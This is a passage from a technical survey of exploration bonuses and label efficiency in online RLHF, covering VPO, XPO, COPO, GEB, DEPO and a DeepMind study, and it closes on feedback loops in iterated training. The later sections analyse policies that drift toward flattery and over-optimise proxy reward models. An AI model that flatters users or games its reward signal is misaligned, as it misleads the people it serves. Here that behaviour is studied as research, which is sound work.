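E_cal[r(x, a)] = 0.

The pessimistic method of Liu and colleagues already used a formula for the advantage of the best achievable value over a baseline's average reward. With the calibration policy as the baseline, that average is zero, so the formula gives J* in terms of the policy alone:

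J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a))].

Substituting this into the objective, and replacing the reward fit with the DPO loss, gives

L(π) = DPO loss + αβ · E_cal[log π(a|x)].

Minimising the new term lowers the likelihood of the calibration responses. Liu and colleagues add the same kind of term with the opposite sign.

Making known responses less likely amounts to optimism because, under the Gibbs formula, a policy gives a response of known reward less often than the reference does only if some other response has a higher implied reward. Suppose the calibration policy always gives the usual response, which therefore has reward 0, and the reference gives it 99% of the time. A policy that gives it only 1% of the time at β = 0.1 implies a best achievable value of 0.1 × log 99 ≈ 0.46.

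### The bonus has two ways to grow

Now let the reference be the calibration policy. It gives the usual response 99% of the time and an untried one 1% of the time, and no label compares the two. Write Δ for the advantage in reward that the fitted model assigns to the untried response, and suppose that Δ must lie between −1 and 1. At β = 0.1, the bonus takes these values:

| Δ | Probability of the untried response | J* |
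|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00005% | 0.009 |
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.530 |

An exact minimiser chooses Δ = 1, which is the optimistic answer. But J* is flat at Δ = 0, where the policy equals the reference and training normally begins. It also rises slightly when Δ is negative, so gradient descent could make the untried response even rarer. This is a small example of the non-convexity that Xie and colleagues warn about.

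In practice, sampling usually breaks the tie in favour of the untried response. About 60% of the time, 50 draws from the reference model don't include that response. The estimated bonus then depends only on the usual response, and lowering the usual response's probability raises the untried one's.

Mei and colleagues prove that VPO's regret grows like √T when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. The bound also contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights. At C = 1, this factor is about 20 for β = 1 and 160,000 for β = 0.1, so the guarantee is weakest when the KL penalty is weak and deliberate exploration is most needed. The theorem also sets α inversely proportional to this factor, so it covers only a tiny bonus when β is small.

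### XPO and the reference's responses

XPO reaches a similar loss by another route. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, obtains a label, and minimises

L(π) = DPO loss + α · Σᵢ log π(aᵢ′),

where the aᵢ′ are all the reference responses drawn so far. They are already in the dataset, so the bonus requires no extra sampling. As Mei and colleagues point out, this amounts to using a different calibration policy in VPO. The weights behave differently, however. VPO adds its bonus once, so its influence fades as labels accumulate, while XPO adds one bonus term per label.

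Xie and colleagues justify the loss by splitting a policy's shortfall into two parts. Write r̂(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) for the policy's implicit reward. For a single prompt,

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_ref[log π(a′) − log π*(a′)] + E[(r̂(a) − r(a)) − (r̂(a′) − r(a′))],

where a comes from π and a′ from the reference. One source of loss is that the policy gives the reference's responses more probability than the optimal policy would, and the bonus works against this. The other is that the implicit reward misjudges how much better the policy's responses are than the reference's. XPO's labels compare exactly these two kinds of response, so they correct this error. Drawing both responses from the current policy instead can fail, as the earlier example with VPO showed.

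A simple case shows how the labels rein in the bonus. Suppose the reference nearly always gives the usual response, and a new response has appeared in a fraction q of the past rounds. Setting the derivative of the XPO loss to zero gives

fitted win rate − observed win rate = (α/β) · π(new)/q.

Suppose α/β is 0.01. A policy that gives the new response half the time overstates its win rate by 0.5 if the response has appeared in 1% of rounds, but by only 0.01 if it has appeared in half of them. So the bonus favours responses that have rarely been tried, even though XPO never explicitly estimates uncertainty.

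The guarantee bounds the shortfall of the best policy produced during T rounds. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

(V + R) · e^(2R) · log T · √(C · log(NT/δ)/T).

Here R is the reward range, C is coverability, N is the number of available policies and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the optimal policy is among those available. It also assumes |log(π(a)/π_ref(a))| ≤ V/β for every policy π and response a, which limits how far any policy can depart from the reference.

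This bound avoids the factor exp(1/β), but the number of labels needed for a given shortfall still grows like e^(4R), which is 55 for a reward range R of 1 and about 490 million for a range of 5. SE-POPO, the method that repeatedly replaces its opponent, removes this exponential dependence on R. The bound is also loose in easy cases. With two responses, rewards between 0 and 1, V = 1, 100 candidate policies and 95% confidence, it falls below 1 only after about two million rounds, even if the omitted constant is 1. Eleven direct comparisons were enough in the earlier two-response example.

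### SELM and counting

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) proposes SELM, which also adds an optimistic term to the reward fit. It then rewrites the reward in terms of the policy, which again gives a DPO loss with an extra likelihood term. The main difference from XPO is that SELM has no theoretical bound on the number of labels, as Xie and colleagues note.

A likelihood bonus does not directly measure how much data there is about a response. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) design their method, COPO, to do so in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. They start from a linear reward and an elliptical confidence set, and choose the policy with the highest value under any reward in the set. This adds a multiple of the elliptical uncertainty of the policy's average features to the usual objective. They prove that regret then grows like √T, with no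 factor of exp(1/β), although the bound still grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights.

For text, they replace the elliptical uncertainty with a bonus based on counts,

α · E_π[1/√(N(x, a) + λ)],

where N(x, a) is the number of times the response has appeared. At λ = 1, a response that has never appeared has a bonus of α, one that has appeared three times has α/2, and one that has appeared 99 times has α/10.

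The two formulas are less closely linked than Bai and colleagues suggest. They cite a lemma stating that the formulas are equal when each response has its own feature, but this is true only for a policy that always gives the same response. If a policy gives two responses equally often and N + λ is 4 for each, the elliptical formula gives 0.35 and the count formula gives 0.5. The lemma also assumes that annotators rate each response individually, but comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. The regret bound therefore doesn't cover the algorithm that Bai and colleagues run.

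Exact counts would be useless because a model almost never writes the same long response twice. COPO instead estimates counts with a coin-flipping network. Each time a response appears, the algorithm attaches a fresh list of random +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the language model's internal representation of the text. The best prediction for a response seen m times is the average of its m lists, and the squared entries of that average have a mean of 1/m. After four appearances, the mean square is about 1/4, so the bonus, which is its square root, is about 1/2.

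Similar texts have similar representations, so the network can recognise a paraphrase of a familiar answer as familiar. But if the network happens to predict values near zero for a response unlike any in the training data, COPO will wrongly treat that response as very common.

### Are these bonuses optimistic at all?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind VPO and SELM fails to produce optimism. They call a bonus optimistic if it pushes on a response's probability more strongly when the policies that collected the data produce that response less often. Their analysis uses the reference policy in place of those policies. They prove that, under reverse KL, adding J*(r) to the reward fit leads to the same set of policies as leaving it out.

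The free constant explains this result. Take any policy and any reward function that implies it. Adding c to the reward changes neither the fit nor the policy, but raises J* by c, so every policy can have any value of J*. The bonus therefore gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Fixing the constant in the most convenient way doesn't help. DPO's implicit reward is r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), and for this reward

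J*(r) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a) · π(a)/π_ref(a) = β log 1 = 0.

The bonus is zero for every policy, so the loss reduces to ordinary DPO.

VPO avoids this by fixing the constant so that the calibration responses have an average reward of zero. In the two-response example, J* then ranges from 0 to 0.53 depending on the value assigned to the untried response. The lemma is correct for a reward without an anchor, but VPO's derivation includes an anchor from the start.

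Li and colleagues extend the objection to other penalties, including forward KL and the Hellinger distance. They show that the bonus, which is no longer constant under these penalties, pulls the policy towards responses the reference already gives. For forward KL, the bonus equals β · E_ref[log(π(a)/π_ref(a))], which is highest when the policy equals the reference.

The missing anchor is the cause here too. Suppose we anchor the reward by requiring the reference's responses to have an average reward of zero. The reference incurs no penalty for departing from itself, so its value is also zero. J* is the value of the best policy, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if no policy beats the reference. A bonus on J* therefore favours reward functions under which some policy beats the reference, whichever of these penalties applies. In the two-response example with forward KL and β = 0.1,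 the bonus for a policy that gives each response half the time is −0.064 without the anchor and +0.032 with it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the losses VPO, XPO and SELM actually use fit within their framework, and they attribute the methods' effectiveness to approximations and adaptations. For VPO, at least, the crucial step was an explicit assumption. However, if the calibration policy is unrelated to the reference, the strength of VPO's push doesn't depend on the reference's probabilities. VPO then satisfies only a weak form of Li and colleagues' condition, in which the relevant derivative may be zero.

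The condition measures how rare a response is under the reference, which is different from uncertainty. By the third round of training, annotators may have judged hundreds of responses of a kind that the reference almost never produces, yet a bonus that satisfies the condition can still push the policy towards more of them.

### What the General Exploratory Bonus changes

The General Exploratory Bonus starts from a function u that decreases as the policy's probability for a response rises. Inserting u into a formula that depends on the penalty produces the bonus. For reverse KL the formula reduces, up to a constant, to the average of u over the reference's responses. XPO's bonus corresponds to u = 1 − log π(a), and Li and colleagues add three alternatives. Two of them show how much the choice matters:

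| Bonus, averaged over the reference's responses | Downward push on log π(a) |
|---|---|
| −log π(a), as in XPO and SELM | 1 |
| −π(a) | π(a) |
| 1/π(a) | 1/π(a) |

The −π(a) bonus acts mainly on responses that are still common, whereas the 1/π(a) bonus acts mainly on those that are already rare. The difference is extreme when π(a) is the probability of a whole response. For a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, the push is about 10⁻⁴⁴ under −π(a) and about 10⁴³ under 1/π(a), so any workable version has to rescale the probabilities. Li and colleagues tune the weight separately for each bonus and report stable results when the bonus is between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss.

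They also apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. This is sensible, but it makes the mechanism harder to interpret, because the DPO loss already lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones, and part of the bonus may just strengthen that effect. Their trained models produce responses that are less likely under the reference model than those from ordinary iterative DPO. This confirms that the policy moves away from familiar text, but it doesn't show that the new text is more informative.

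### Measuring uncertainty from past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026) objects instead that many bonuses are averages over the current policy's responses, and that past comparisons cover too few of those responses to give a reliable estimate. A few unlucky labels can then lead the policy to abandon a promising kind of response before anyone has tested it properly.

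This criticism applies to COPO, whose bonus averages over the policy's own responses. COPO estimates the gradient from the reference's responses, weighting each by π(a)/π_ref(a). In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the rare response a weight of 94, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that response is sampled. The criticism applies less directly to VPO and XPO, because their likelihood terms average over the calibration policy or the reference, and developers can sample from these as often as they need without paying for labels.

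The proposed remedy, DEPO, returns to elliptical uncertainty. It represents each response by the average of a frozen language model's last-layer activations, compressed to 512 numbers. It uses these numbers as features and scales each pair's elliptical uncertainty to give a radius b(a, a′). The bonus is the average of

σ(r̂(a) − r̂(a′) + b(a, a′)),

where a comes from the policy and a′ from a second sampling policy. This is an upper estimate of the chance that a wins. If the two implicit rewards are equal, a radius of 0.1 gives 52% and a radius of 0.5 gives 62%, so the policy gains by choosing responses that past comparisons have barely tested.

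The practical algorithm avoids constant resampling by evaluating a simplified bonus on stored pairs, which weakens the mechanism considerably. For a stored pair the radius is a fixed number, so it can affect training only by changing the slope of the sigmoid. The algorithm scales the radius to 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the slope by at most 2%. If the code follows the published formula, the uncertainty term can hardly explain a large improvement. The formula also gives the second response a plus sign, but the bonus as defined favours making that response less likely, so a minus sign appears to be missing.

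The theoretical gain is doubtful as well, because the regret bound that the paper presents as an improvement is never better than the old one, apart from constants and logarithms. Without further assumptions, the exploration part of the bound grows like d√T, where d is the number of features. If every round's comparisons vary by at least γ in each feature direction, the paper replaces this with √(dT/γ) plus a term that doesn't grow with T. But the paper also assumes that feature differences have length at most 1, so the variation across all d directions adds up to at most 1. This means γ can't exceed 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

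### Where the freed probability goes

A likelihood bonus determines which responses should become rarer, but not which should replace them. Suppose training lowers only the common response's score in the three-response example, until its probability falls from 90% to 50%. The other two responses share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, so the uncommon one rises from 9% to 45% and the best one from 1% to 5%.

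An exact minimiser would raise the probability of the best response more, but it would raise that of a worthless response just as much if it were equally rare and untried. Labels are then needed to tell them apart, and, as noted earlier, this takes many labels when there are many unrelated kinds of untried response.

Language models can also obtain the bonus without exploring anything useful. A 200-token response becomes 148 times less likely if each token's probability falls by about 2.5%, or if only the first word becomes 148 times less likely. In the second case, the model may give the same answer with a different first word. COPO and DEPO can partly avoid this because paraphrases have similar representations, but a response with a novel representation isn't necessarily better. Bai and colleagues found that responses grew longer in a later training round, and suggest that their bonus may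 have encouraged this because longer responses differ more from earlier ones.

Optimism therefore depends on accurate labels. XPO's bonus makes a worthless response more likely only until that response loses comparisons with the reference, which would never happen if the pseudo-labels came from a reward model that overrates it.

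## How many labels has deliberate exploration saved in experiments?

Most experiments on exploration bonuses give every method the same number of labels and then compare the trained policies. The number of labels that a lead saves depends on how quickly the other method is still improving. A one-point lead in win rate over a passive method saves about 2,000 labels if 10,000 more labels would raise the passive method's win rate by five points, but at least 100,000 if they would raise it by only 0.1 points.

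### Gains from the bonuses

In each test in the table, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained for three rounds on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the preference labels. The passive baseline was iterative DPO with the same prompts and number of rounds. Each gain is the difference in win rate against the starting model on held-out prompts, in percentage points.

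Li and colleagues used the labeller URM to test their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) and rerun three earlier bonuses. Chen and colleagues used the labeller GRM to compare SE-POPO with XPO, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also used GRM for DEPO.

| Bonus | Starting model | Labeller | DPO's win rate | Gain | Variation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
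| SELM | Mistral 7B | URM | 78.4 | −0.9 | Not reported |
| SELM | Llama 3 8B | URM | 73.1 | +1.1 | Not reported |
| VPO | Mistral 7B | URM | 78.4 | +0.2 | Not reported |
| VPO | Llama 3 8B | URM | 73.1 | −1.5 | Not reported |
| XPO | Mistral 7B | URM | 78.4 | +1.3 | Not reported |
| XPO | Llama 3 8B | URM | 73.1 | −0.7 | Not reported |
| GEB, three variants | Mistral 7B | URM | 77.5 | +2.1 to +3.1 | Five runs, standard deviation about 1 |
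| GEB, three variants | Llama 3 8B | URM | 72.9 | +1.0 to +1.7 | Five runs, standard deviation about 1 |
| XPO | Llama 3 8B | GRM | 72.4 | +0.6 | Not reported |
| SE-POPO | Llama 3 8B | GRM | 72.4 | +1.0 | Not reported |
| DEPO | Llama 3 8B | GRM | 72.5 | +1.6 | About ±0.5, number of runs not stated |

None of the three earlier bonuses clearly helped both models in the reruns. If single runs have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so most of these gains and losses could be due to chance.

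The evidence for GEB is stronger because it comes from five runs of each method. With the usual KL penalty, five of the six comparisons with DPO were statistically significant. But the team chose each bonus's weight from five values, and DPO has no such weight to tune. On Mistral, the −π(a) bonus led by 2.6 points in a single run when it was restricted to rejected responses and by 1.4 when it was not, so up to half of the gain may come from a stronger push against rejected responses.

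SE-POPO's theoretical advantage went largely untested, because Chen and colleagues dropped the part of the bonus that requires new samples during training. Generating those samples was too slow, and reweighting stored responses worked very poorly. The remaining part lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO does. The trained model also wrote answers about 4% longer than DPO's, and Chen and colleagues think this part of the bonus encourages length.

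Length doesn't explain all of the gains, however. On AlpacaEval 2, with a different judge and a correction for length, DPO scored 36.1%, XPO 38.2% and SE-POPO 40.1%. DEPO later reached 41.6%. In tests by Li and colleagues on the same benchmark, the three GEB variants scored between 24.9% and 28.3%, compared with 25.7% for DPO.

The results for DEPO don't look like an independent replication. Its paper lists 18 average rewards for DPO, XPO and SE-POPO's core method. Thirteen match the earlier figures from Chen and colleagues to two decimal places, and the other five differ by at most 0.04, even though the reported variation is between 0.10 and 0.37. The baseline figures therefore probably come from largely the same runs. DEPO's own results also vary in a way that the bonus can't easily explain. With a tenth of the usual bonus weight, the average reward was −3.89, whereas one would expect it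 to fall between DPO's −2.36 and full DEPO's −1.94.

Bai and colleagues tested COPO on Zephyr and Llama 3 models, with an off-the-shelf reward model as the labeller. In each round, the model generated one new response to every prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst from among this response and a stored pair of responses. They report that COPO outperformed several online methods on instruction-following and academic benchmarks. Since two of every three candidates came from the stored data, the experiment tested adding some exploration to an existing dataset.

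### Converting the gains into labels

Chen and colleagues report results after every round, which allows a rough estimate of the saving. DPO's win rate was 72.4% after three rounds. SE-POPO's was 68.2% after two rounds and 73.3% after three. If SE-POPO's win rate rose linearly between those rounds, it reached DPO's final score after about 2.8 rounds and saved about 6% of the labels. The same calculation for prompts from AlpacaEval gives 11%. For XPO, the saving is about 4% on both sets of prompts. For DEPO, it is 10% on the first set and 16% on AlpacaEval.

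These estimates are uncertain, because a one-point error in a win rate changes the saving by about 6 to 10 percentage points. Even so, they are far below the exponential savings that theory allows in the worst case, probably because good answers to ordinary chat prompts aren't rare. DPO's win rate was still rising by about six points per round, so passive sampling was finding plenty of useful comparisons.

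### Harder problems

Li and colleagues also ran a test in which exploration should matter more. They started with 17,000 mathematics problems, removed about 5,000 that the model Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, and trained it on the rest. A program checked the answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model solved 56.9% of test problems within 16 attempts when trained with DPO, and between 61.9% and 62.8% when trained with the GEB variants.

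This is GEB's largest gain, and it occurred where theory predicts one. But the filter was mild, since a problem that the model solves one time in ten has an 81% chance of passing it. Each training pair also needed one correct answer, so a problem contributed no pairs until the model had sampled a solution. The results don't include a score for the starting model, so it is unclear whether GEB taught the model new solutions or only stopped DPO from reducing the variety of its attempts. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the gain is fewer than two of the 30 problems.

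A test of DEPO on programming suggests the opposite. The labels came from running each program on test cases. The first-attempt success rate was 62.5% with DEPO and 57.6% with DPO on easy problems, 18.8% and 14.5% on medium ones, and 9.7% and 8.7% on hard ones. In percentage points, the gain was smallest on the hard problems, where correct programs are rarest.

The clearest success is on a toy problem with 1,000 options, where the reference policy almost never picks the best one. Li and colleagues trained each policy for 5,000 updates of 32 comparisons each. DPO settled on an inferior option, while all three GEB variants found the best one. This confirms that a bonus can work as intended when there are only 1,000 options.

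### Did the responses become more novel?

If exploration explains the gains, the bonuses should change which responses annotators get to compare. GEB did make the final responses less likely under the reference model, but other measures of variety barely changed. Li and colleagues measured the share of four-word sequences in the sampled text that were distinct, which was 84.2% for DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% for GEB. For two-word sequences, the −π(a) variant scored slightly lower than DPO, although it had the highest win rate on Mistral.

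The team also used GPT-4 to rate the responses from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). DPO averaged 1.24 and the GEB variants averaged between 1.08 and 1.32, so the less likely text was about as coherent as DPO's.

The evidence that DEPO gives broader coverage comes from the 512 numbers that represent each response. The paper measures how evenly the collected comparisons spread over these 512 directions by dividing an effective number of directions by the total, which gives 0.73 for DPO and 0.81 for DEPO. It also reports that ten directions account for 69% of the variation with DPO and 59% with DEPO. These figures contradict each other. If ten directions hold 69% of the variation, the effective number is at most 10/0.69² ≈ 21, which is 4% of 512, not the reported 73%. The published table therefore can't support the claim of broader coverage until someone corrects it.

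None of these measures shows that a bonus found good responses that passive sampling would have missed. Researchers could test this directly by saving the responses from runs with and without the bonus, asking the same labeller to judge them, and counting the highly rated kinds of answer that appear in only one run.

### Google DeepMind's study

A different approach achieves a much larger saving by changing which comparisons are made, without adding an exploration bonus to the policy's objective. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that this approach matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. They say earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

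They also describe a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, which found that using uncertainty to choose comparisons can substantially improve a reward model. But the language model stayed fixed, so the better reward model never led to better responses for the next comparisons. The new study trains both models together.

The team started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 varied prompts for training, with one comparison per prompt, and kept 1,000 each for tuning and the final evaluation. To simulate annotators, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator scored both responses and picked the winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability given by the scores, so the labels were noisy. The same simulator measured the final win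 rates against the starting model.

Labels arrived in batches of 64. The study compared four ways of using them:

- **Offline:** the starting model writes all the responses. The team then trains a reward model on the labels and a policy against that reward model.
- **Periodic:** after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the team retrains both models from their starting weights on all the data so far. The new policy writes the next responses.
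- **Online:** both models receive a small update after every batch.
- **Information-directed:** this is the online method with one main change, which is that uncertainty in the reward model determines which two responses to label.

In the online method, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them chosen at random. After the reward model is updated, the policy trains on this pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It then trains on 64 more prompts with pseudo-labels from the reward model, which picks the two best and two worst of 16 responses. For each batch of true labels, the policy therefore trains more on pseudo-labels than on the true labels.

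### A reward model with an ensemble of heads

Asghari and colleagues measure uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z and can return a different score for each value of z. The score at z = 0 is the main estimate and is used to train the policy. Values from 1 to 100 give alternative scores, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty, as in the ensembles used for pessimism.

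All the scores use the same large network to process the text. Each alternative adds the outputs of two small networks, called heads. One head keeps its random initial weights, while the other learns from the labels. Where there are many labels, the trained head learns to compensate for the fixed one, and the 100 scores agree. Where there are few, the scores still differ because of the random weights.

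This adds only a few per cent to the number of parameters, because the 100 heads share one large network. But the uncertainty estimate covers only how the heads use that network's representation of the text. If that representation omits a difference that matters to annotators, no head can detect it, and all 100 scores may be wrong together. The team suggests modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as a next step.

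For each of the 120 pairs among the 16 responses, the algorithm uses each of the 100 alternative scores to compute the probability that one response beats the other. It then requests a label for the pair whose probabilities vary most.

If half of the heads put the first response's chance of winning at 90% and the other half put it at 10%, the variance across heads is 0.16, and one label provides good evidence about which half is right. If every head puts the chance at 50%, the variance is zero, because the heads agree that the two responses are equally good. The variance is also close to zero if every head puts the chance near 99%.

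The rule therefore avoids a weakness of Active Preference Optimization. In the earlier example, that method chose a pair testing humour, even though the result was almost certain, over a more useful pair testing detail. The new rule picks the detail pair because the variance of its win probability is about 50 times higher.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the effect with a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Before any training, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Labelling the first pair would mostly reveal a preference about wording, whereas the second tests whether the reward model can recognise a correct answer.

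This is deliberate exploration in the choice of what to label, but the responses still come from ordinary sampling. If the policy gives an excellent kind of answer 1% of the time, two random draws include it with a probability of 2%, and 16 draws with a probability of 15%. Good selection among 16 candidates can therefore make a label on such an answer at most about seven times as likely. If the policy gives the answer once in a million draws, 16 candidates will almost never include it, and an optimistic bonus would still be useful.

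### The term that prevents collapse

In the team's experiments, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then rapidly got worse. Keeping an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate limited the decline, but neither worked as well as the team's solution, which they call an affirmative nudge.

Their policy update multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a signal,

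P(a beats a′) − ½ + ε,

where P comes from the reward model and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. A separate penalty keeps the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights. Since this average moves with the policy, the method doesn't aim for the Gibbs policy of a fixed reference model.

The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives the better response a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for that response and −0.2 for the other. An illustrative nudge of ε = 0.05 changes them to +0.25 and −0.15. Training still favours the better response, but it now raises the probability of sampled responses more strongly than it lowers it.

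Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not explain why. If they sampled responses from the policy's full distribution, the nudge would have no effect on average, because raising every response's probability in proportion to its frequency leaves the distribution unchanged. But they sample only from the five most likely tokens at each step. Lowering the probability of a poor response can shift probability to tokens outside the top five, which are never sampled, so training never corrects the shift. The nudge moves probability back towards the tokens that are sampled. This would explain the benefit, but only an experiment that samples from the full distribution could confirm it.

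### What the tenfold saving measures

The tenfold figure compares the information-directed method with offline training, so it combines the gain from training online with the gain from deliberate exploration. Comparing the information-directed method with the online method isolates the second gain better. These two methods differ in which pair the simulator labels and in the heads of the reward model, but the heads probably matter little by themselves, since replacing the simpler head didn't help the other algorithms. Asghari and colleagues plot both learning curves and call each gain enormous, but they give a number only for the combined saving.

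The offline policy trains on random pairs. The online policy trains on new labels for its own responses, but also on the best and worst of 16 candidates, on additional unlabelled prompts and with the nudge. Some of its lead may therefore come from using the reward model more intensively, which wouldn't require new labels during training.

The periodic method doesn't help to separate these effects at 20,000 labels because it is the same as offline training until its first update, which comes after 25,600 labels.

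The team also tried online learning without a separate reward model, as in DPO. Their best version improved on offline training but fell well short of the online method with a reward model. The methods that use bonuses in the table above are all variants of DPO, so a reward model might have helped them more than a better bonus.

A tenfold saving in labels can come from a small improvement in quality. Suppose an offline policy loses 30% of comparisons, and training it on ten times as many labels reduces that to 24%. A method that reaches 24% with the original number of labels needs 90% fewer labels than the offline policy does to get there, but its win rate is only six points higher when both use the original number. The less the offline policy improves with extra labels, the larger the saving that the same gain in win rate represents.

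### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels with their method would match one billion with offline training. This is an extrapolation. They fit each method's win rate w after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each method, and extend the two curves. The billion labels in the projection are 5,000 times as many as the training prompts allowed in any run.

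The estimated saving depends heavily on the exponents. For it to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. A ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230 times at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500 times. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it match the information-directed method, and the ratio of labels would have no meaning.

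### Simulated annotators and computing costs

The team chose a simulator much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy so that its preferences would be too complex for the smaller models to reproduce exactly. This makes the test more realistic than one in which the reward model can learn the labeller's preferences perfectly. But the simulator, like the other simulated labellers, is more consistent than a group of people, and it also judges the final policies, so the saving with human annotators could be smaller.

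Other groups would find the result hard to reproduce, because the prompts come from an internal collection and the paper gives no values for the nudge, the penalty weight or the learning rates. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce it.

The information-directed method needs fewer labels than offline training but generates more responses for each one. Both it and the online method generate 32 responses per label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for an unlabelled one. Offline training generates about four, assuming that it also uses batches of 64 to train the policy. At equal performance, the totals are similar, at about 640,000 responses for the information-directed method with 20,000 labels and 800,000 for offline training with 200,000.

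Waiting for human labels may be a bigger obstacle than computation. With batches of 64, a run of 20,000 labels needs 313 rounds of annotation, and training has to pause after each round until the labels arrive. A simulator produces them almost immediately. With human annotators, a developer would probably use larger batches, so more of the comparisons would be chosen with an outdated reward model. The study doesn't test how much of the saving would remain.

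## What goes wrong when training and labelling run in a loop?

In online preference learning, annotators judge the policy's responses, their labels determine the estimated reward, and that estimate determines the next policy. Over-optimisation occurs within a single round because the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. New labels should fix this, but the loop can also preserve an error or make it worse.

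### When new labels correct an error

Suppose a reward model overrates flattery. New labels can correct this only if annotators compare flattering answers with plain ones. If half of the policy's answers are flattering, 50% of sampled pairs contain one of each. Once 99% are flattering, only about 2% of pairs do. The other pairs provide almost no information about how annotators value flattery, because its effect cancels out when both answers flatter. A developer who discards earlier comparisons may then lose most of the evidence against flattery, even if every label is correct.

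Retraining on accurate new labels can fail to correct a reward model that is too small to represent the true reward. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulate a policy that searches a ten-dimensional space for a narrow peak in true reward. The reward model is a small neural network retrained on the 50 most recent examples, all with exact ratings. The policy first moves towards the peak and then drifts away, because the network's errors lead the policy to regions where new data do not correct those errors. This drift was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network helped substantially.

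More labelling does not correct an error that the annotators share. If they prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 62% of the time, they in effect add 0.5 to the flattering answer's reward. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy then multiplies the ratio of flattering to plain answers by e⁵ ≈ 148, and more labels only bring the trained policy closer to this target.

### Four rounds with a reliable labeller

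Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the favourable case, in which the labeller also defines the true reward. The labeller was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy had 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, the labeller labelled them, and the team trained a new proxy reward model. PPO then optimised the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). The team varied three parts of this loop.

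| Part of the loop | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the proxy | Newest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward given to the policy | Newest proxy, the average or minimum of all proxies' scores, or one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter proxies, but the average and minimum improved greatly with 160-million-parameter ones |
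| Policy at the start of a round | The supervised model, the last round's policy, or a mixture of weights | The supervised model was most reliable |

When every round used all the data and included a restart, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, although the gains were small after the third. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive at high divergences for every method of combining the data. Some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

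Keeping all the data probably helps mostly because there is more of it. By the fourth round, that proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the others trained on 1,000. A sample of 1,000 from all four rounds was only slightly better than the newest 1,000, so variety across rounds mattered less. But every version had collected 4,000 labels, so training on only 1,000 wasted three quarters of them.

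Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of randomness during prolonged training, which left the policy's samples too similar for PPO to recover, even with a newer reward model.

### A labeller that always prefers the latest model

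At the opposite extreme, labels can reward whatever the model already does. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. They then ran repeated cycles of DPO, always labelling the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected.

When each cycle continued from the previous weights, the trait often grew, sometimes to an extreme. Some models began writing short, repetitive sentences. Restarting from the original model in each cycle mostly prevented the trait from growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

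The continuing runs also used each cycle's starting model as the KL reference. Moving the reference this way makes the combined penalty over successive rounds much weaker, so the experiment doesn't show whether the inherited weights or the moving reference caused the growth. Supervised training on the model's own outputs rarely amplified a trait. For free-form documents, it did so in 12 of 270 trials.

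### Length and other labeller biases

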